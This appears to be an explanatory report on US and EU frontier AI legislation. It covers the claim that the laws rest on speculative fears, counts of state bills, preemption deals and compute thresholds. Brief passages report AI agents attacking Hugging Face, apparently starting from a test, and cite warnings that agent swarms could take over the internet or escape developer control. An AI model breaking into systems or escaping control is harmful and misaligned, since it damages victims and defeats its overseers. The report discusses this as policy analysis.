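# Do AI laws rest on speculative fears? The evidence, and the influence of think tanks and practitioners

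## What is the claim that AI laws rest on speculative fears, and who makes it?

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have proposed laws aimed at disasters that the most capable artificial intelligence systems might cause. Critics object that no such disasters have happened, and that a small group of research organisations persuaded lawmakers to worry about them. Defenders answer that testers can now measure the relevant abilities, and that laws passed after a catastrophe would come too late. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what people mean when they call a danger "speculative".

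### Frontier models, capabilities and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws need a more precise test, usually the amount of computation used to train the model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, uses training cost and revenue instead. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system only if the computing to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

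A frontier AI law applies to developers of frontier models and concerns severe harms. Other AI laws cover particular uses, such as hiring or lending. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, complains that calls for "AI regulation" conflate the two. He thinks governments can and already do regulate uses, but have much less control over development at the frontier.

A capability is something a model can do in tests, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one event, and each statute sets its own thresholds. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed a bill that would let the federal government halt a model only if there were an imminent risk of it causing $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological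 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developers' control, as Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* explains.

### How a bill becomes law

A member of Congress often starts by circulating a draft for discussion. Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, was still at this stage in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Once a member introduces the text, it gets a number and goes to a committee, where most bills go no further. If the committee approves it, the chamber's leaders decide whether the full House or Senate will vote on it (the "floor" stage). Both chambers must pass the same text, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. The president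 then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress.

A count of AI bills is therefore of little use unless it gives the stage they reached. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Both majorities fall short of two-thirds, so Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto by President Trump. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees that veto as an opening for light-touch rules.

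States pass AI laws too, with a governor in the president's place. Congress can override them, which lawyers call preemption.

### From the open letters to December 2026

- March to October 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests.
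- 2024: The European Union adopted its AI Act. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill.
- 2025: President Trump revoked Biden's order. Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and California enacted a narrower frontier law, SB 53.
- June 2026: The White House issued an order on advanced AI, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law the next day. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sets both beside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of the same period.
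- July 2026: AI agents built on OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 2026: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Trump called AI danger a "hoax", then signed a voluntary safety accord with six company heads.
- December 2026: Congress had three substantial frontier AI proposals before it, one of them still a discussion draft. By the account of Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would give a regulator in the Commerce Department power to block dangerous models.

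Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", in posts reproduced in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* also quotes him telling a conference that day that "we have to be a little bit careful". House Speaker Mike Johnson then gave reporters a much narrower reading, saying the hoax was the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

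People can sincerely hold a speculative fear, but a hoax requires someone to deceive others deliberately. Many critics think the fears are unfounded without thinking anyone made them up. Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, alleges something organised. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop".

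### Four meanings of "speculative"

1. The harm has not occurred. Nobody has yet died or lost money in the way the law aims to prevent.
2. The capability does not yet exist. No present model can do the dangerous thing, and the worry concerns a future one.
3. The path from capability to harm is untested. A model succeeds in a test, but nobody knows whether that would lead to disaster outside, where attackers also need equipment and luck, and defenders respond.
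4. The probability cannot be estimated. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so any figure expresses somebody's judgement.

A cyberattack by AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that does $1 billion of damage is speculative in three ways. The harm has not occurred, since nobody has reported an agent attack with losses on that scale. The path from a break-in to such a loss is untested, and a few incidents in one summer are too few to estimate a rate. But the capability to break into a real company exists, as agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

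The answer also changes with small differences in how the fear is worded. Amodei's own version, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, is speculative about capability as well.

A law can be accused of resting on speculative fears even when it follows a real event. The AI Kill Switch Act came straight after the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The July breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill apparently would not have covered the incident that prompted it.

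### Free-market critics: the cost of imagined dangers

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has probably made this version of the claim most often. Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that European-style rules treat entrepreneurs as guilty of "some theoretical future crime" until they prove otherwise. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* gives his general principle that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should address specific abuses.

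The magazine City Journal accuses a "well-funded network of activists and nonprofits" of seeking licences and limits on computing "based on speculative projections". It cites the economist Will Rinehart, who put the compliance costs of existing AI regulation at anywhere from $4 billion to $177 billion. The upper figure is more than forty times the lower one, so the burden on innovation is itself a rather uncertain forecast. The magazine also argued that AI progress was slowing, which now looks wrong. By December 2026, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* was describing frontier models that solve complex multistep problems on their own. The complaint about cost still holds, since rules can be expensive whether progress is fast or slow.

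Others point to past alarms that proved false. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" and recalls the famines that writers predicted in the 1960s. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) adds the doomsday prediction based on the Mayan calendar. These failures give some reason to distrust people who forecast doom, but they aren't evidence about what a given model can do. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* cites opposite errors by epidemiologists who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 and an energy agency that underestimated solar power for over a decade.

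Investors tend to make this claim more bluntly. Brad Gerstner, who runs Altimeter Capital, called the September warnings "hyperbolic scare tactics" and suspected a political agenda, CBN reports.

Some critics in this camp accept that AI is dangerous. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, grants that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and asks where the risk lies and whether a proposed law targets that point. Thierer would accept federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules. He criticizes state laws on frontier models and measures like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes prison terms of up to 20 years and an open-ended pause. He and a colleague attack the act in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). Critics like these mainly question how heavy a legal duty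 an uncertain danger can justify.

### Critics of present harms: attention in the wrong place

A second group focuses on discrimination, surveillance and work. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, argues that lawmakers should first work out which harms are most likely, and that there is ample evidence of harm from systems that misclassify people. He also objects to describing models as scheming, because he thinks it distracts people from the company that set the model's goals and may lead them to trust a brittle tool too much. The Hugging Face attack, nine months after he wrote, makes it harder to argue that frontier models are brittle, but it doesn't weaken his point about bias. He describes the people who worry about AI risk as well-meaning.

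In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) see "mass panic", ask why existing laws would not be enough, and fear that companies coordinating a slowdown would form a cartel. The trade group NetChoice (2023), from the opposite side of politics, had also recommended relying on existing law.

Other people with the same concerns want to address both present and future harms. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future wants companies to answer for harm already done and wants rules to prevent more. Jayapal's draft combines union seats on company boards with federal approval of high-risk systems. Common Dreams described the ten-year ban on state regulation as a threat to state laws against discrimination, and that threat did not come from frontier legislation. The claim that frontier laws crowd out other protections therefore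 needs evidence.

### Academic sceptics: numbers nobody can check

The best-known statement of this version of the claim is a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They argue that insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but forecasters of extinction by AI have no past cases or theory to work from and must rely on personal judgement. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two, they add, does not show that a forecaster can predict rare, distant events. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

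Critics who call the fears speculative can cite published estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, puts the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, though that is a vaguer outcome than extinction. Winter and Bullock take the dangers seriously but concede that precaution offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risk. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate quickly.

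This objection hits hardest at laws whose justification needs a number. It has less force against a duty to report accidents.

### The defenders' case

Defenders can accept that the harm has not occurred but deny that this counts against a law meant to prevent it. Their case rests on the capabilities that already exist, the difficulty of reversing some outcomes, and timing. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models grow more powerful. Most of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the December proposals, would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress waited for a disaster before starting work, that delay would come on top of the time it took to pass the bill.

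AI companies have also warned of the danger themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says developers are telling governments that their success could well end human life, and he compares their work to Russian roulette. Trump mockingly asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. But people usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. That reasoning fails if the rules would protect the incumbents, as Wimbish and Dayen suspect.

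The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* disputes Thierer and a co-author on cost. It argues that trillion-dollar companies would barely notice the burden and that the two never estimate it. Rinehart's range does not settle this, because it covers AI regulation generally. Supporters of frontier law in principle may still oppose a particular bill. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the Great American AI Act the best federal attempt so far but said that Congress should not pass it as drafted.

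Defenders of AI laws reply that a risk isn't necessarily small just because its probability is unknown, and that doing nothing also carries risk. Critics answer that this reasoning would justify a restriction against any disaster anyone can imagine. Their underlying disagreement is about how much proof a law needs.

### What would have to be true

The claim bundles several statements, and a person could accept one and reject the next:

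- Catastrophic risks dominate AI legislation and push out laws on discrimination, privacy or work. A count of bills, by subject and by stage, bears on this.
- The duties in frontier AI laws depend on forecasts. The statutes can settle it duty by duty: a company can report an accident without predicting anything, but a regulator who blocks a model has to judge what it might do.
- Models lack the feared capabilities, or add little to what a search engine already offers. Tests and incidents are the evidence here.
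- Lawmakers should have more proof than they now have. Facts alone cannot decide this, because it depends on the cost of each kind of mistake.
- Research organisations and their donors, more than events or voters, put these dangers on the agenda. The histories of particular bills in California and Congress can test that, along with funding records. Even if it is true, the dangers might still be real.
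- People who build AI do not share the fears, or voice them for commercial reasons. Surveys, and what these people have done at some cost to themselves, are relevant.

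## How many AI bills concern catastrophic risks, and do they crowd out other AI laws?

Very few AI bills concern catastrophic risks, by any published count. US state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and only two of those that became law, in California and New York, were frontier AI laws. These laws are speculative in the sense that the harm they aim to prevent has not occurred. It is harder to establish whether they crowd out other AI laws, because a count of laws doesn't include those that were never written.

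### Counting the bills

The totals depend on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, uses a broad definition that includes driverless cars, facial recognition, budget items and committees that study AI. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* and *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, state legislators introduced fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Of the 2025 bills, 144 became law.

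*The State of State AI* (2025), by the data protection nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, has a much shorter main list. It covers 210 bills tracked that year and leaves out those on government use and strategy that put no direct duty on industry. Counts of enacted laws vary as well. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at roughly 100. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) gives 159, plus 37 laws on data centres, from a count kept by Brennen's centre at New York University.

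State legislators seem to have introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025 but passed slightly fewer. The National Conference of State Legislatures had listed over 800 AI bills by 20 March, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, puts the session's total above 1,500. Brennen counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025.

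People who want Congress to override state AI laws cite the large number of state bills. Trump's adviser David Sacks cited 1,200 bills to argue that fifty states were going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that only 26 of the previous year's bills became laws that directly regulated AI companies. Its data came from MultiState's November 2025 snapshot, which counted 1,136 bills, 136 of which became law. By that count, about 12 percent of bills became law, and about 2 percent became laws that directly regulated AI companies.

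### What the laws are about

Deepfakes are the most common subject of the 136 laws in MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025). Sixty-five restrict fake images, audio or video of real people, and most of those punish the person who makes or spreads the fakes. Another 19 apply only to public bodies. One of these, in California, requires police to disclose when AI wrote a report. A further 26 impose no duties on anyone. Some extend a study committee, for example, or allow tests of driverless cars.

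The remaining 26 laws impose duties on private developers or on deployers, the businesses that use an AI system in their work. Most are narrow. Oregon barred anything that isn't human from using nursing titles, and several states stopped health insurers from letting an algorithm alone deny treatment. Nevada barred utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. It isn't clear that any utility had tried this, so narrow laws, too, may address harms that haven't occurred.

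Introduced bills cover a different mix of subjects from enacted laws. In the Future of Privacy Forum's chart of 2025 bills, government use made up 14.6 percent, automated decisions and other "high-risk" uses 11.7 percent, employment 9.6 percent, health 8.8 percent and chatbots 3.8 percent. Frontier and foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) made up 2.9 percent. Despite the share of bills on employment, none of MultiState's 26 enacted laws deals specifically with hiring or managing workers.

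Other researchers report different shares, partly because one bill can fit several categories. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* assigned 223 bills to public-sector governance, up to 22 percent of the thousand or so it covered. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026) counted 168 health bills in 2025, up from 15 in 2023, including bills on both government and private uses. An older Virginia Commonwealth University review of state bills from 2019 to 2024 found fairness, privacy and anti-discrimination clauses in many bills that were mainly about something else. None of these reviews places frontier models near the top of its categories.

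Companion chatbots, programs that act as a friend or partner, were the fastest-growing subject of AI legislation in 2026. Two states had passed laws on them in 2025. Brennen reports that by July 2026 legislators had introduced more than a hundred such bills and enacted 14, in six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. In the first half of 2026, states also passed 28 data-centre laws, many to protect households from higher electricity bills, and at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI.

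Bills in Congress are harder to count by subject, because members pack many subjects into one bill. The American Leadership in AI Act, for example, would combine more than 20 earlier proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists data centres, frontier model safety, cybersecurity, workers' welfare, civil rights and national security as likely priorities for 2027. Frontier models take a larger part of the discussion in Washington than in the states. But on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for energy projects and protection for electricity customers from data-centre costs.

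### The frontier share, worked several ways

The share of frontier AI laws runs from about 1 percent to 25 percent, depending on what goes underneath the line.

| What is counted | Frontier share | Working |
|---|---|---|
| State bills introduced in 2025 | 2.9% | Future of Privacy Forum's "frontier/foundation" category; 8.3% if "AI safety" is added |
| State laws enacted in 2025 | 1.4% | 2 of the 144 that MultiState counted |
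| Only those with duties for private companies | 7.1% | 2 of 28 in the same count |
| Only those with broad duties for developers, to November 2025 | 25% | 1 of 4 in MultiState's earlier snapshot |
| State laws enacted in the first half of 2026, plus Illinois | 1.8% | 2 of 110, from Brennen's 109 |

The figure for bills introduced is based on very few bills. If the smallest slice of the chart, finance at 0.4 percent, is a single bill, then the chart covers about 240 bills, and only about seven concern frontier or foundation models. The "AI safety" category may include bills unrelated to mass casualties, so 8.3 percent is better read as an upper limit.

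The 2026 row contains two laws. Connecticut's protects whistleblowers at frontier companies and requires nothing else of those companies. Illinois's goes further than California's and New York's by adding a requirement for yearly outside audits. The Illinois bill was awaiting signature when Brennen counted, but the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (August 2026) lists it as enacted.

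The answer changes again if laws are weighted by how many people they reach. California, New York and Illinois have about 72 million of the country's 340 million people, roughly a fifth, but their frontier laws reach beyond their residents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which a developer can hardly limit to one state's customers. A safety plan published for California, for example, is in effect published for everyone. However, the heaviest duties fall on a handful of very large companies. A state law on AI in health insurance reaches fewer people, but it can determine whether a patient gets an operation.

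A small share doesn't show that frontier laws are trivial, since the counts give Oregon's rule on nursing titles the same weight as California's SB 53. The counts do rule out the strong version of the critics' claim, that most AI laws address speculative catastrophes. They also weaken the link that free-market critics often draw between fears about frontier AI and the burden of fifty sets of rules. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, warned of fragmented requirements on behalf of a technology trade association, but the bills in question covered chatbots, children's safety, watermarks and digital replicas as well as frontier models. Engine similarly complains that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations, most of which would remain if every frontier law were repealed.

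### Do frontier bills push out other laws?

California and New York both passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and both also passed laws on present harms that year. California passed SB 53 along with laws on companion chatbots, fake medical credentials, pricing algorithms and deepfake pornography, and New York passed a companion chatbot law in addition to its frontier law. Legislatures and bill sponsors have limited time, but these examples suggest that frontier bills did not use up so much of it that states neglected present harms.

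The pattern continued in 2026, while public warnings of catastrophe grew louder. In September, California's governor signed a law that stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a fight over the bill between its sponsor, a labour federation, and the state chamber of commerce. In October, New York banned a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children, including flattery and claims to have emotions, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

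This is weak evidence against displacement. California and New York have large legislatures that pass many laws on many subjects, and they might have passed even more on discrimination and work if nobody had mentioned extinction. But it does mean that anyone who claims a large effect has to identify which laws would have passed otherwise.

The best candidate for a type of law that was crowded out is broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by systems that screen job applicants, tenants or borrowers. Colorado enacted such a law in 2024. Other states considered about a dozen bills with similarly broad duties for deployers in 2025, but none of the discrimination bills became law, and Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest. Colorado then delayed its law and in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker one. Brennen calls this a "near total collapse".

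Frontier bills do not seem to have caused Colorado to replace its AI law. Lawmakers there had struggled for a year to agree on how far to cut the law back, and they replaced it while Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department were suing over it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pressure came from a company and a federal administration that wanted less regulation, and they would presumably have sued even if catastrophic risk had never come up.

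Federal pressure may also explain why states moved towards particular subjects, though the evidence is only suggestive. An executive order of December 2025 threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money, but it listed child safety and data-centre infrastructure among the subjects that the federal government should leave alone. A great deal of state legislation on both subjects followed. Brennen thinks the order may have helped shape what states passed, though both subjects would have drawn attention anyway. He also found that only 29 states had enacted an AI law by July 2026, down from 39 a year before. States that had passed one differed little in party control from those that had not, and the difference in broadband funding between the two groups looked likely to reverse once California acted.

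The same administration was hostile to frontier bills. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if many minors could use their chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill failed, so neither its rules on catastrophic risk nor its rules on protecting children became law.

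### An experiment on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a different version of the claim, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, having registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various AI risks.

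At least in the short run, the headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants in all the experiments were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

Legislative time is much more limited than public concern. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a committee chair who schedules a hearing on biological weapons has one fewer day for hearings on tenant screening. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are strong evidence against the idea that extinction stories make voters forget about discrimination. But they measured reactions to only a few headlines, so they cannot show what happens after years of coverage or how lobbyists use a senator's alarm. They also provide little evidence about which issues lawmakers will give up to pursue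 others.

### Frontier rules in exchange for preemption

A trade of that kind is the more direct way to displace other AI laws. Congress could adopt national rules for frontier models and, in the same act, stop states from making their own. Members who worry about catastrophe would get federal duties, in exchange for the preemption wanted by companies and members who dislike a patchwork of state laws. If the preemption clause were broad, it could also override state protections unrelated to catastrophe.

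This nearly describes the Great American AI Act, the draft that Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Rep. Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill. Fear of what frontier models can do therefore helped win a Democrat's support for a freeze on state law, which is the best evidence the critics have.

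Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page congressional draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems, though states could still have regulated how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and submit to audits, among other duties. The auditing and transparency duties would have expired at the same time as the ban unless Congress renewed them.

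On its face, the bargain would have removed mainly the states' frontier laws, because California's SB 53 and New York's law regulate development, whereas bans on sexual deepfakes or automated firing regulate use. Preemption proposals would often remove state laws on catastrophic risk first. The White House framework of March 2026 proposed barring states from regulating AI development but letting them keep their general laws on children, fraud and consumers, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would have overridden state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

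Development and use are not cleanly separate. New York's chatbot law prohibits certain product features, so a company has to build its chatbot differently to comply, and its lawyers could argue that this is a rule on development. A duty to test a hiring model for bias before selling it raises the same problem. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze and predicting that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their concern was reasonable, since even a state that won might have spent much of the three years waiting for the ruling.

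Some of the people most worried about frontier models also disliked the exchange. The main objection in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) came from a safety group that thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Khan was concerned that preemption could start quickly, while the federal duties relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist, so for a time there might be no working state or federal law.

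Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, the bill would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors and the states' own purchasing rules. Nearly everything in the 2025 counts would survive, apart from the frontier laws, though it is unclear how broadly courts would read "developer".

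### How the December 2026 bills treat state law

After the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. In her summary of 19 November, she proposes "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but not those that protect people more. Rep. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has a similar position and would reject federal standards that stop states from setting stricter ones, according to Broadband Breakfast.

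By early December the revised FRONTIER Act had two rivals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". If Congress passed any of them in this form, states could keep their rules on discrimination, chatbots and deepfakes, and could regulate frontier models more strictly than federal law. The leading proposals no longer included the exchange that had made displacement plausible in June.

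Under a federal floor, someone must still decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. Suppose a state requires incident reports within three days but no audits, while the federal act requires audits and allows fifteen days for reports. The state law is more protective on reporting and less protective on audits, and a court might compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole. Companies would also still face more than one standard, which they wanted a federal law to prevent.

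*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a debate in Washington on 1 December, where three speakers proposed different roles for Congress and the states. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give Congress catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, wants one national approach and argued that inconsistent rules burden small firms most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center would have Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Fiefia's division would keep most existing AI laws out of a federal deal on frontier AI, but it would also sacrifice state frontier laws like the one he tried to pass,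 unless Congress made an exception for them.

Even with their new majorities, Democrats will need some Republican votes to get a bill through the Senate, and Republicans could well make preemption their condition again. The White House asked for it in its March framework, and Obernolte sought it for months before that.

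## What do the laws on frontier AI require, and which duties depend on forecasts?

The frontier AI laws that American states have enacted mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents. A regulator can enforce those duties without predicting anything. The European Union's rules require more judgement about the future. Several bills in Congress would require much more, and at least one would permanently ban a kind of AI that may not exist yet.

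### The state laws

New York's RAISE Act changed a good deal after legislators passed it in June 2025. The version they passed applied to companies spending at least $100 million on training. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib 2025) describes its two main duties. A company had to write and publish a safety protocol. It also had to adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage. The state could seek between $10 million and $30 million from a company that failed at either duty. To enforce the second, a court would have had to decide how likely a disaster was and how much precaution it deserved.

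Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law drops the second duty. The law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its requirements fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

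Much of the amended text follows California's SB 53, whose core requirement is also a published safety plan, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and it requires a yearly outside audit, so a company cannot be the only judge of its own conduct.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the class because of what it can do or how many people use it.

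According to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), the act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. Developers must also protect the models against theft and tampering. The act defines the harm much more loosely than the American laws do, and sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. A systemic risk can be any reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if it can spread widely. A company therefore has to anticipate a much wider range of harms, and the Commission has to judge whether it has done enough to address them.

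These duties began in August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, five hundred times New York's highest fine for a single violation. The Commission can also tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

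### How a compute threshold works

Developers can estimate the computation that training will take from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of text (often a word or part of one) that the model learns from. Each parameter needs about two operations per token to process the text and about four more to work out how its value should change:

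operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Training one with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nine times the EU's threshold and 10 percent below the American one. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.02 × 10²⁶ and the American laws would apply as well, though nobody would expect the extra text to make a safe model dangerous.

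Further training can also push a model past the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, the leading federal bill, counts the computation used in the original run plus any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of training would bring the 15-trillion-token model to 1.05 × 10²⁶.

Legislators like to use computation to decide whether a law applies because a company knows the figure before it starts training, and nobody has to examine the finished model. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, but it is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is.

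Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, which reduces the computation needed to train them. If the 1-trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

Training methods also improve. If a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today and better methods halve the requirement every year, a developer could produce it with 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the American laws would not cover the model. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer on each problem, and a count of training operations doesn't reflect most of that gain. The subject of the training data matters too. A small model trained only on the genomes of viruses could be more useful to a bioweapons maker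 than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

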